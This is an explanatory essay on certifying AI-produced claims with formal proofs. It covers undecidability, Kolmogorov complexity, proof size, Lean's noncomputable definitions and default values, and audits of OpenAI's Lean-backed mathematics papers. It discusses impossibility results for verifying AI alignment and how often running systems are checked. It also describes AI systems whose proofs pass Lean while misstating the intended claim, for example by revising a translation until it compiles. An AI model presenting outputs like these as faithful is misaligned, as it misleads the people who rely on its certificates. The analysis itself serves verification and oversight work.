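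AI systems have begun to reduce such lists. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(2,5)* page covers machines with two states and five symbols. One contributor used GPT-6 and the mathematical AI system Aristotle to obtain proofs for 22 of these machines, and another confirmed the proofs in Rocq in November 2026. Twenty of the 22 run for ever, and 37 other machines remain undecided. Failing for a long time to find a certificate is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

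A model can also answer correctly without producing a valid certificate. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave language models 2,328 C programs from a verification contest and asked whether each halts on every input. A model that answered "no" also had to describe an infinite path through the program, which a separate tool checked. GPT-5 scored 0.98 for the programs that halt and 0.97 for the others, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. But only 41.4% of its correct "no" answers came with a valid path, so a user who accepted only certified "no" answers would have discarded most of the correct ones.

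In reply to the halting problem, Omohundro argues that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems so that a proof is possible. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) develops the same idea. It starts with components that have the desired property and combines them using operations that preserve it, so everything built this way has the property too. One design in the paper tests each output of a model and substitutes a fixed, approved output if the test fails. As long as the model and the test always halt, every output that leaves the system passes the test. The proof takes one line and doesn't depend on what is inside the model.

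I find no gap in this reply as an answer to Rice's theorem, but it has a price.

The designer has to give up systems that are safe but don't fit the scheme. The test also has to capture what people mean by an acceptable output, and Melo and colleagues consider this the main practical difficulty.

### Shortest programs and simplest explanations

One familiar kind of claim almost never has a certificate. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x in some fixed programming language. The Python program `print("01"*500000)` prints a million binary digits. It has 18 characters, or 144 bits, so it certifies that K(x) is at most 144 for that string, and a checker only has to run the program to verify this.

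A lower bound means that no shorter program prints x. Running the shorter programs can't confirm this, because some may still be running when the checker stops, and one of those might print x later.

Yet a simple count shows that most strings have high complexity. There is at most 1 program of length 0, 2 of length 1, 4 of length 2 and so on, so the number of programs shorter than n − 10 bits is at most

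1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 2¹⁰ of the 2ⁿ strings with n bits have K(x) below n − 10. This means more than 99.9% have K(x) of at least n − 10.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Gregory Chaitin proved that for every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and has checkable proofs, there is a constant c such that the system cannot prove "K(x) > c" for any particular string x, so it cannot certify that a string's complexity exceeds c. *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity* (Chaitin, 1974) presents the theorem as a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

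The proof uses a program that searches all the proofs in the system, stops at the first that establishes "K(x) > L" for some string x, and prints that x. Suppose the proof checker, the axioms and the search routine take 100,000 bits, and L is 200,000, which takes another 18 bits to write down. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 100,018 bits would print a string that the system had proved to need more than 200,000. The system could also verify that run, so it would contradict itself. If the system is consistent, the search never succeeds, and c is at most 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. Chaitin likens the proof to Berry's paradox, in which a phrase such as "the smallest number that no phrase of under twelve words describes" uses eleven words to describe a number that supposedly needs at least twelve.

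If x records the results of a million fair coin tosses, the probability that K(x) is at least 999,990 is over 99.9%, but the formal system in the example cannot prove that K(x) exceeds 200,000. nLab notes that a system may even be able to prove that all but finitely many strings have complexity above its limit, without being able to prove it of any particular string. The confidence that K(x) is high comes from knowing how x was produced, and a user who receives a string from an AI system does not know this about the string.

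The same problem affects the claim "no simpler explanation exists". Suppose an AI system finds a program that reproduces a set of measurements. The program is a certificate that an explanation of that length exists. If "explanation" means any program that reproduces the data, the claim that none is shorter is a lower bound on K(x), and no certificate is possible for a bound above the constant.

The claim becomes checkable if it is limited to a specified set of alternatives. Suppose the measurements are 0, 1, 8 and 27 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the proposed formula is x³. A quadratic would have equal second differences, but here the differences are 1, 7 and 19 and the second differences are 6 and 12, so no quadratic fits. A claim about all programs that finish within a million steps is also decidable, since a checker could run them all, but even at a length of 100 bits there would be far too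 many programs to run in practice.

### When the certificate is too long

The halting problem doesn't arise for ordinary neural networks. Melo and colleagues point out that a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes and has finitely many possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ inputs, or about 10²³⁶. A certificate is useful only if it is far shorter than this search.

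Logical formulas with true-or-false variables are the standard example. The formula

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y)

is satisfiable, which means that some choice of values makes it true. The certificate is "x and y are both true". Add the condition "(not x or not y)" and no choice works. The proof is short in this case, because the conditions "x or y" and "x or not y" together force x to be true, while the other two force it to be false. In a formula with thousands of variables, a certificate of satisfiability still needs only one bit per variable. A proof that no choice works may have to go through an enormous number of cases.

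NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. The certificate's length and the checking time must grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. In the class coNP, every "no" has such a certificate. A proof system that gives every unsatisfiable formula a short proof exists if and only if the two classes are equal. Most researchers expect that they differ. Proving this would settle the P versus NP problem, which remains open.

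The largest well-known example concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². The question is whether the numbers from 1 to n can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for n = 7,824 but not for n = 7,825. The certificate for 7,824 is a list of colours, one bit for each number, which fits in 978 bytes. Their proof for 7,825, which may not be the shortest possible, took up 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as much. Programs can check it, but no person could read it and most recipients couldn't store it.

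The claim "this is the best move" is harder to certify. To certify that a chess move forces checkmate, a program has to list an answer to every possible reply at each turn until mate. If the opponent always has 30 legal moves, a mate in two needs 30 lines of play and a mate in ten needs 30⁹, or about 20 trillion. Certifying that a move is the best also requires showing that no alternative leads to a better result. Gumbau Mezquita notes that chess has about 10⁴⁴ possible positions, so working backwards from the final positions would settle every one of them, but nobody could carry out the computation.

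No short certificate for a best move is known in general. Complexity theory describes how the difficulty grows with board size, so it doesn't rule out a short argument for the ordinary 8 by 8 board. Interactive proofs could help with games of limited length, but only if the prover had already solved the game. Some claims about the best option do have short certificates, such as the claim that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. Where none is available, an AI system may still be able to certify a weaker claim, such as that a move wins a piece by force or that a delivery route is within 2% of the shortest possible.

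### The impossibility papers of 2026

Several papers apply these results to AI and draw stronger conclusions. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for verifying AI systems can be at once sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size). A procedure can have any two of these properties. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Methods that calculate rough bounds on a network's outputs are sound and fast but often inconclusive. A benchmark score is fast and passes every system that does well on the benchmark, including some that are misaligned.

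The part of the argument about computing time is sound. If a network breaks a rule, an input that makes it do so is a short certificate of the failure. But for a common type of network, deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete, so no fast method is always right unless P equals NP. A network that never breaks the rule may have no short certificate of that fact, just as an unsatisfiable formula may have no short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models, with their fixed context windows and finite precision, face this problem of computing time and not strict undecidability.

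The part about testing applies only to verifiers that see only a system's outputs on finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a system with one parameter, θ, that takes an input x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so tests on other inputs cannot tell them apart. But a verifier that reads θ can compare it with 0.05. A tester who knows this threshold could also try x = 0.05, which gives 1 for the aligned system and 0 for the misaligned one. A formal proof works from the code or the weights, so only the argument about computing time applies to it.

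Agarwal also trained a small network to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, but a fast bounding method could certify no more than 49% of the region. This illustrates how a sound method can be inconclusive, though the claim about the whole region may have been false, since the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) interprets Agarwal's results more narrowly, as limiting the prospects for a general procedure without implying that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

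Gumbau Mezquita finds a similar three-way conflict and extends it to systems that rewrite themselves. He accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the search may take too much computation to be practical. He shows that, for some rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a certificate of lasting safety.

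That conclusion rests on the same mistake about quantifiers. Suppose the first version of a program prints 2, and each later version prints a number 2 larger than the last. Every version computes something new, yet one line of algebra proves that all of them print even numbers. That proof holds even though the same rewriting rule could break other programs, and it may be impossible to decide in general which ones.

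A more useful system could install a new version only if a fixed checker accepted a proof that the version was safe and would follow the same rule for its own successors. If the first version is safe and the checker is sound, every later version is safe too. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar arrangement, called proof-carrying code, and points out that the system must forgo safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Necula's scheme has the same drawback, since it rejects safe code that arrives without a proof.

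Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can always tell whether a system will keep its assigned goal. For any program P, they construct a system that pursues its goal while simulating P one step at a time, and switches to another goal if P halts. Deciding whether every such system will keep its goal would therefore solve the halting problem. They state that the theorem doesn't cover fixed time horizons, restricted classes of systems or procedures that may decline to answer. Most certificates proposed so far fall within those exceptions.

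Li and colleagues infer that oversight has to continue while a system runs, and calculate how far apart the checks can be. If each unit of work is correct with a probability of at least 0.95, given that the earlier ones were, then 13 units in a row are all correct with a probability of at least 0.95¹³, or 51%. For 14 units this falls to 49%, so a designer who wants at least an even chance that all the work between checks is correct would check after every 13 units. This is a reasonable way to supervise a system that has no proof. Where a program can verify each output against a specification, they accept that the need for human checks during operation can fall almost to zero, and that the remaining risk is that the specification does not match the intended goal.

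## Reading formal statements whose definitions cannot be computed

A valid proof can show that something exists without identifying it. A classic example is the theorem that there are irrational numbers a and b for which aᵇ is rational. If √2^√2 is rational, then a = b = √2 works. If it is irrational, then a = √2^√2 and b = √2 work, because aᵇ = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2. One of the two cases must hold, so a suitable pair exists. Lean accepts this kind of proof, even though it doesn't show which pair works.

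An author can also give such an unidentified object a name and prove theorems about it. A reader who sees only the theorems may assume that someone has identified the object.

### Lean's "noncomputable" label

A noncomputable definition specifies an object mathematically but gives no program that produces it. In Lean, such definitions usually rely on the axiom of choice, which takes a proof that a collection is not empty and returns one of its members. Lean's *Axioms and Computation* explains that the proof contains no information about how to find that member, so Lean has nothing to run. Lean therefore requires the author to mark the definition `noncomputable`. According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can still check the definition and use it in theorems.

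A function may need the label even if a program could do the same task. The manual's example is a function that returns the contents of a box, or some other value if the box is empty. It needs the label if the axiom of choice supplies the other value, but not if the author names a default.

The absence of the `noncomputable` label is also only weak evidence that a definition can be computed. Roux (2024), in *non-computable non-non-computables?*, asked other Lean users whether an unlabelled definition could still be uncomputable. Mario Carneiro answered with a function that only calls itself, forever, declared with the keyword `partial`, which lets a function run without end. Lean allowed this function to stand in for the axiom of choice. Carneiro used it to define an unlabelled function that determines whether any program halts, then proved in Lean that no program computes it. A missing label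 means only that Lean can generate some code, which may never finish. Running `#print axioms` on the definition itself shows that it uses choice.

Roux was asking on behalf of a project to work out which of about 4,700 algebraic laws imply which others, which amounts to some 22 million yes-or-no questions. Someone could define the table of answers as "yes if law A implies law B, otherwise no" and prove in one line that the table is correct, without answering any of the questions. Carneiro recommended publishing an explicit list of implications and non-implications, with a proof that all the other answers follow from it.

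The same trick works for optimisation. Suppose a user asks an AI system for the shortest round trip through 60 cities. There are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible trips, and because that number is finite, at least one trip must be the shortest. The AI system can use choice to define `bestTrip` as such a trip and prove that no trip is shorter. The certificate is valid, but the user still doesn't know the order in which to visit the cities. Defining `bestTrip` by an exhaustive search would remove the label but wouldn't help the user, since the search would never finish in practice. The user should ask for the ordered list of cities as well as the theorem.

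### Real numbers and limits

Real numbers introduce noncomputable definitions even when nobody is trying to cheat. A program can represent a real number by returning, for any n, a fraction within 10⁻ⁿ of it. A computer can compare two such numbers by calculating both ever more precisely. This eventually reveals any difference, but it never ends if the numbers are equal, as √2 × √2 and 2 are.

No method can test equality for all such numbers. Given a program P, let x be 10⁻ⁿ if P halts at step n, and 0 if P never halts. We can approximate x to within 10⁻ⁿ by running P for n steps and answering 0 if it hasn't halted. But x is exactly 0 only if P never halts, so a test for equality would solve the halting problem, as Colyer (2020) notes in *Toward an API for the real numbers*. *Towards an API for the Real Numbers*, the paper Colyer summarises, describes a calculator that uses number theory to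 settle equality in many of the cases users meet.

Lean can prove that every real number either equals 0 or doesn't. A definition of the form "if x = 0, do A, otherwise do B" also requires a way to decide which case holds, and Lean supplies one using the axiom of choice, which provides no algorithm. A controller specified this way can be proved correct even though it can't be run. The version that does run will use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, so the proof doesn't automatically apply to it.

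A proof that a best value exists may also give no way to compute it. For example, we can number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, run them side by side, and add 2⁻ⁱ to a total whenever program i halts. The total never falls and never exceeds 1, so it has a limit, s. Lower bounds on s are easy to certify. If programs 1 and 3 have halted, s is at least 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.625. But if we could tell that the total was less than 2⁻¹⁰ below s, we would know that any of the first ten programs still running would never halt, because halting would add at least 2⁻¹⁰. A method for calculating s to any desired precision would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists, even though the total gets arbitrarily close to s.

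### Specifications built on uncomputable ideals

Some theories of AI define ideal behaviour in terms of quantities that, like Kolmogorov complexity, cannot be computed. One is the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives a weight to any string of data. Each program whose output begins with that string contributes 2⁻ᴸ to the weight, where L is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count more. *AIXI* is an imaginary agent that uses this prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward, and it is also uncomputable.

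Theorems about uncomputable ideals can still have ordinary proofs. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites the result that predictions from the Solomonoff prior converge to the correct ones if the data come from a computable probability distribution. A checker could verify a proof of this result without evaluating the prior.

A claim that a real system approximates the ideal needs its own proof. Suppose a system has found programs with a total weight of 0.003 that predict 0 as the next bit, and programs with a total weight of 0.001 that predict 1, so it puts the probability of a 0 at 75%. If an 8-bit program that is still running later predicts a 1, it will add 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004, to the weight for 1, and the probability of a 0 will fall to 38%. Certifying every program the system has found does not limit the total weight of the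 programs it has missed.

A quantity is *limit computable* if some program produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on it, or gets as close as required. The total above approaches s in this way. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not limit computable, and conclude that finite computation cannot approximate it. They also construct a limit-computable version whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible.

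A developer might build an agent on that version and cite the theorem with ε = 0.01. But the 0.01 applies to the behaviour the guesses eventually settle on, and the theorem gives no limit on how long that takes. Anyone who receives such a certificate should look for a second theorem that gives a numerical guarantee about the agent's behaviour after the amount of computation it will actually get.

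### Default values

Noncomputable definitions pick out something that exists, but formal statements can also refer to things that don't, such as 1/0. Lean's division has to return a number for every pair of inputs, so Lean defines any number divided by 0 as 0. *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* (Paulson, 2021) defends this practice, which Isabelle/HOL shares. The definition cannot introduce a contradiction, because at worst it describes a slightly unusual operation. It also lets laws such as (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z hold without exceptions, though x/x = 1 still requires x to be non-zero.

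One alternative is the proof assistant PVS, in which authors must prove that a divisor isn't zero. Another is *free logic*, in which one can't assume x = x before establishing that x is defined. Paulson describes PVS as a niche choice and reports that free logics haven't caught on.

Default values mislead readers who take the symbols in their usual sense. *A Formal Refutation* (2026), written by an AI pipeline, sets out to refute the claim that any number divided by itself is a whole number. It takes "whole number" to mean a positive one and points out that 0/0 is 0 in Lean. The proof is valid, but it establishes only a consequence of that convention. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* includes a theorem that gives the value of the Riemann zeta function at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined.

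Specifications can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a web service must keep failed requests divided by total requests below 0.01. Lean defines 0/0 as 0, so a service that never receives a request meets the specification.

Division of natural numbers can also surprise readers, because Lean rounds the result down. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an inequality in which n^(3/2) became n¹ because Lean evaluated 3/2 as 1. For n = 100, this term is 100 instead of 1,000. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof quickly proved the inequality, but it was not the one the project needed.

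### A theorem about a number that does not exist

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) audits OpenAI's Navier–Stokes formalisation and uses a default value to show how autoformalisation can go wrong. Autoformalisation is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. In the paper's example, a textbook lists many polynomials with whole-number coefficients, picks one, and defines n as the least natural number for which the polynomial has no natural-number roots. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

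Suppose the polynomial is x + y − n. For every n, it has the root x = n, y = 0, so the n in the textbook's definition doesn't exist, and neither does r.

Lean nevertheless accepts a translation, which in condensed form looks like this:

```
noncomputable def least : Nat :=
  sInf {n | ∀ x y : Nat, x + y ≠ n}
noncomputable def r : Rat := 1 / (least + 1)
theorem square_r : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
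```

In Mathlib, `sInf` returns the least element of a nonempty set of natural numbers, and 0 if the set is empty. The set here is empty, so `least` is 0, r is 1/(0 + 1) = 1, and the theorem amounts to 4 = 4. The tactic `ring` proves it without evaluating r, because the identity holds for every rational number.

The theorem is harmless, but the same device can produce much more misleading ones. Let n be the least even number from 4 upward that is not the sum of two primes, or 0 if there is no such number. Lean can prove that n is even and is not the sum of two primes. This sounds like a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, but the proof works whether or not the conjecture is true, because 0 is also even and not the sum of two primes.

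A recipient can guard against this by asking for a separate proof that the set is not empty. In the polynomial example no such proof exists because the set is empty, which can be proved in one line. The `noncomputable` label cannot replace this check, since it would appear even if the set had a least element.

### How hard faithful translation is

Bastounis and colleagues then ask whether an AI system could always tell if such a number exists. They measure the difficulty with the *Solvability Complexity Index* (SCI), the smallest number of limits needed to solve a problem. The index is 0 if a program can always finish with the exact answer, and it is 1 for the halting problem. To decide whether a program P halts, another program can guess "runs for ever" until P halts and then switch to "halts". Its guesses settle on the right answer, but there is no general way to tell when they have.

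Two limits determine whether the textbook's n exists. Given two bounds, N and M, we guess that n exists if some number up to N has no root with x and y up to M. For x + y = n with N = 10 and M = 4, we wrongly guess that n exists, because 9 and 10 have no root with x and y up to 4. Raising M to 5 corrects the guess, since 9 = 4 + 5 and 10 = 5 + 5. For each fixed N, the guess eventually stops changing as M grows, and these final guesses eventually stop changing as N grows.

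Bastounis and colleagues prove that one limit isn't enough for polynomials with at least nine unknowns besides n, so even a machine that could solve the halting problem would sometimes fail. They then add more alternations of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n. Each alternation adds a limit, so the index can be arbitrarily high, and for all these problems together it is infinite. In this sense they call faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem with a finite index.

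The mathematics is sound, but the result is narrower than that phrase suggests. It applies to a single translator that must handle every text in these families and must always return either a faithful translation or the verdict that none is possible. It doesn't apply to a translator that may also answer "unresolved", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would often have to answer "I don't know". The theorem also doesn't imply that any particular text is hard to translate, as the one-line argument about x + y = n shows. It applies to human translators too, but they usually manage because an author who defines a least number normally proves first that there is one.

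A translator can also leave the question open by adding an assumption to the theorem, as in "if such an n exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". Anyone who receives the certificate can see this assumption, unlike the default value of 0, though a strict reader could object that the textbook did not include it.

The more serious problem for current practice is that some AI systems keep revising a translation until Lean accepts it. In the textbook example, such a system stops as soon as it tries `sInf`, and it returns a mistranslation. If it also had to prove that n exists, it would never be wrong on that point, but it would sometimes run forever.

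### Proofs that yield a program

In constructive mathematics, a proof that something exists has to produce it, and a proof of "A or B" has to establish one of the two. The argument about √2 is not constructive because it never settles which case holds. A constructive proof of the same result takes a = √2 and b = log₂ 9, which is also irrational. Then aᵇ is the square root of 9, or 3.

*Program extraction* is the use of software to turn a constructive proof into a program. Euclid's theorem, for example, is that for every n there is a prime larger than n. The proof multiplies the numbers from 1 to n, adds 1, and takes the result's smallest factor greater than 1. For n = 5 the result is 121, and its smallest factor greater than 1 is 11. The extracted program therefore returns 11, which is correct, though 7 would be too.

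Any inefficiency in the proof carries over to the program. For n = 1,000, the program first calculates a 2,568-digit number, while a simple search upward from 1,001 finds the prime 1,009 on the ninth attempt.

Restricting mathematics to constructive methods also weakens some theorems. If a continuous function is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other, the usual intermediate value theorem gives a point where it is exactly 0. The obvious way to find that point is to keep halving the interval according to the function's sign at the midpoint, but if the value there is exactly 0, computing its sign may never finish. The constructive version guarantees only a point where the function is as close to 0 as desired. That may be enough for engineering, but any proof that relied on the exact root needs rewriting. Mathematicians have been proving theorems with no direct computational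 meaning since the nineteenth century, so many proofs would need similar work.

Lean offers an easier compromise. An author writes an ordinary program and then proves it correct using any classical reasoning, including "either A or not A". As *Axioms and Computation* explains, such reasoning doesn't stop the program from running as long as it isn't used to produce data. This form is the right one for a recipient who wants an object and not merely a theorem about one, and running the program on an example is a good way to check whether it produces anything.

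### Asserting only what has a witness

Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, applies the constructive standard from mathematics to what chatbots tell the public. In matters that affect people's health, liberty or political decisions, an AI system should answer "yes" or "no" only if it can show a certificate that an auditor can check and citizens can dispute. Otherwise it should answer "Undetermined". Jülich's example is a question about whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. The certificate would cite a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms and state the $500,000 threshold for "serious". A citizen could then accept the finding and still challenge the threshold.

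Jülich also argues that an interface that certified an answer in every case would amount to a decision procedure for the question. Where no such procedure is available, the interface must sometimes leave the question open. A translator can avoid the limit set by the theorem about autoformalisation in the same way.

Jülich's rule makes a system withhold many correct answers. GPT-5, for example, would have had to withhold most of its correct "no" answers in the halting test by Sultan and colleagues. Jülich accepts such losses where the stakes are high, arguing that a system's overall reliability gives citizens nothing specific to challenge.

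The rule is harder to defend when indirect evidence is strong. Suppose a laboratory mixes samples from 20 batches of baby food and the mixture tests positive for a toxin. The laboratory then knows that at least one batch is contaminated, but not which. Jülich requires an exhibited witness for a claim that something exists, so on a strict reading the answer to "Is any batch contaminated?" is "Undetermined" until someone identifies a contaminated batch. Parents would want to hear "yes" sooner. The rule could allow this if the public standard counted a positive test on the mixture as sufficient, but then the answer would depend mostly on the choice of standard, not on the demand for a witness.

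## Checking that a formal theorem says what the paper says

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), shows an attempt to state it in Lean much like this one:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The symbol `∀` means "for all", and `ℕ` is notation for `Nat`, which includes 0. Setting x = y = z = 0 and n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because, with no proof to check yet, it checks only that the statement is well-formed. Adding the conditions x > 0 and y > 0 fixes the statement.

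A sound checker will never accept a proof of the faulty version, so this mistake can't mislead someone who receives a proof. It could mislead someone who receives a refutation, since an AI system asked to prove or refute the faulty version would correctly refute it. Mistakes that make the formal statement easier to prove than the claim are more dangerous, because Lean can then accept a proof while the claim remains unproved.

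### A Goldbach theorem with a one-line proof

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes. It covers even numbers from 6 upward and primes other than 2, and in condensed form it looks like this:

```
theorem almost_goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
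    ∃ p q, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧
      (p + q) - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by decide, by decide, by omega⟩
```

In ordinary arithmetic, (p + q) − n = 0 means that p + q = n. But Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, because there are no negative natural numbers, so 6 − 20 is 0. The last condition therefore requires only that p + q is at most n. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even number from 6 upward, and the proof does little more than name them.

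Six kernel checks correctly accepted the theorem, because it is true as written. Karazoupis then tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers and found that it had the correct sum only for 6. A reader can find the problem in a few seconds by trying n = 8.

A one-line proof of Goldbach's conjecture would make anyone suspect that a condition in the formal statement was too weak. A proof of several million lines could have the same flaw in a single definition, and its length would not make readers suspicious.

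### Finding the statement and tracing its definitions

The reviewer must first find the headline statement, the theorem meant to match the paper's main result. Developers can make this easy. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI's August 2026 release of ten results has a separate folder of statements for rechecking the proofs, and the word `sorry` appears only in that folder.

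The reviewer then has to read every definition in the statement, every definition those use, and so on down to Mathlib, whose definitions human experts have already checked. How long this takes depends on how many of these definitions are already in Mathlib. One of OpenAI's October results, for example, is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for error.

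Other statements need far more. Buzzard reports that a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. At a minute a line, a reviewer would need about 93 hours to read the 5,600 lines and two years of full-time work to read all the imported code.

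Many of those definitions describe the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that don't belong to any infinite family. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

A proof of the theorem is good evidence that the list isn't missing a group. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a wrong definition had left off one of the sporadic groups, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove. In the extreme case, an entry that covered every finite simple group would make the rest of the list unnecessary. A reader can guard against this by asking for proofs of known facts about each definition. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition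 that gives any other number must be wrong.

### Small cases and the comparison with the prose

The easiest way to test a formal statement is to check small cases. The useful ones are edge cases, such as 0, 1, the empty set and the smallest nontrivial case. Checking these exposes the errors in both the faulty Fermat and Goldbach statements.

Comparing the formal statement with the paper takes more knowledge of the subject. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, classifies the mistakes found in such statements. Only 9 of them, about 3%, are slips of syntax such as missing brackets. Other categories include misunderstandings of Lean's numbers and operations, wrong quantifiers and missing hypotheses. Even changing the order of the quantifiers can make a true statement false. For example, "for every n there is a prime larger than n"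 is true, but "there is a prime larger than every n" is false.

Some hypotheses are missing from the formal theorem because the paper never stated them. Specialists in a field may all know that "ring" means a commutative ring, and a translator who doesn't know this will produce a different theorem. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which covers the literature on finite simple groups, points out that two sources may use one name for different objects, or define the same object in different ways. A formal statement can then match one source but be incompatible with a theorem taken from another.

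The source may also be wrong. *Formal Conjectures* has a category for problems that changed as authors repeated them, usually through misprints. Even a perfect translation of the latest paper then gives the wrong problem, so the reviewer has to check the original statement.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the company was providing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more. Buzzard reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. But for around 38 (13%) of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

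Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, without restrictions. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this result impressive in itself, but it isn't the conjecture. A reader who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a problem in topology, also leaves out that paper's main theorem.

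OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that some formalisations were unfinished on the release date and the company published what it had. The repository's description, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warns that the papers are at different stages of verification and that some results without Lean code "could have issues". Even so, anyone who sees a paper beside a Lean file will tend to assume that the file proves the paper's main theorem. Finding the file's headline statement is enough to correct this assumption.

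The published counts don't agree. Forty-five per cent of the 722 papers is about 325, while the count of theorems is 290. Buzzard doesn't explain the difference, but several papers can concern the same theorem. A month earlier, Leech and colleagues had put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, apparently of the 372 problems, which would be about 156. *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) reported 162 papers with a main result checked in Lean, or 22% of the 722. Since 162 is also 44% of 372, these may be problems rather than papers. No source settles this, and OpenAI has been adding files, so a reader should look at the individual result and ignore the percentages.

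Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November Buzzard found that people had still not done the tests systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean code makes a result more reliable, because if 55% of the papers have no Lean code, three papers chosen at random would all lack it about one time in six.

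### A true theorem with a wrong argument

Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)² and (x + 1), which are never negative in that range. Lean confirmed the theorem, but the argument the model was given is still wrong.

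The same separation appears in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow with an outside force can stop being smooth after a finite time. Lean checked the proof. Torres (2026), in the AI and science newsletter *No. 025*, reports that 10,000 agents produced the proof in 88 hours. Bastounis and colleagues compared the written paper with the Lean code and found that some intermediate steps differ.

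One difference is in a lemma about functions F that repeat in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. The lemma gives the function φ whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F, and bounds φ and its derivatives. To bound the first m derivatives of φ, the paper uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem uses the first m + 5.

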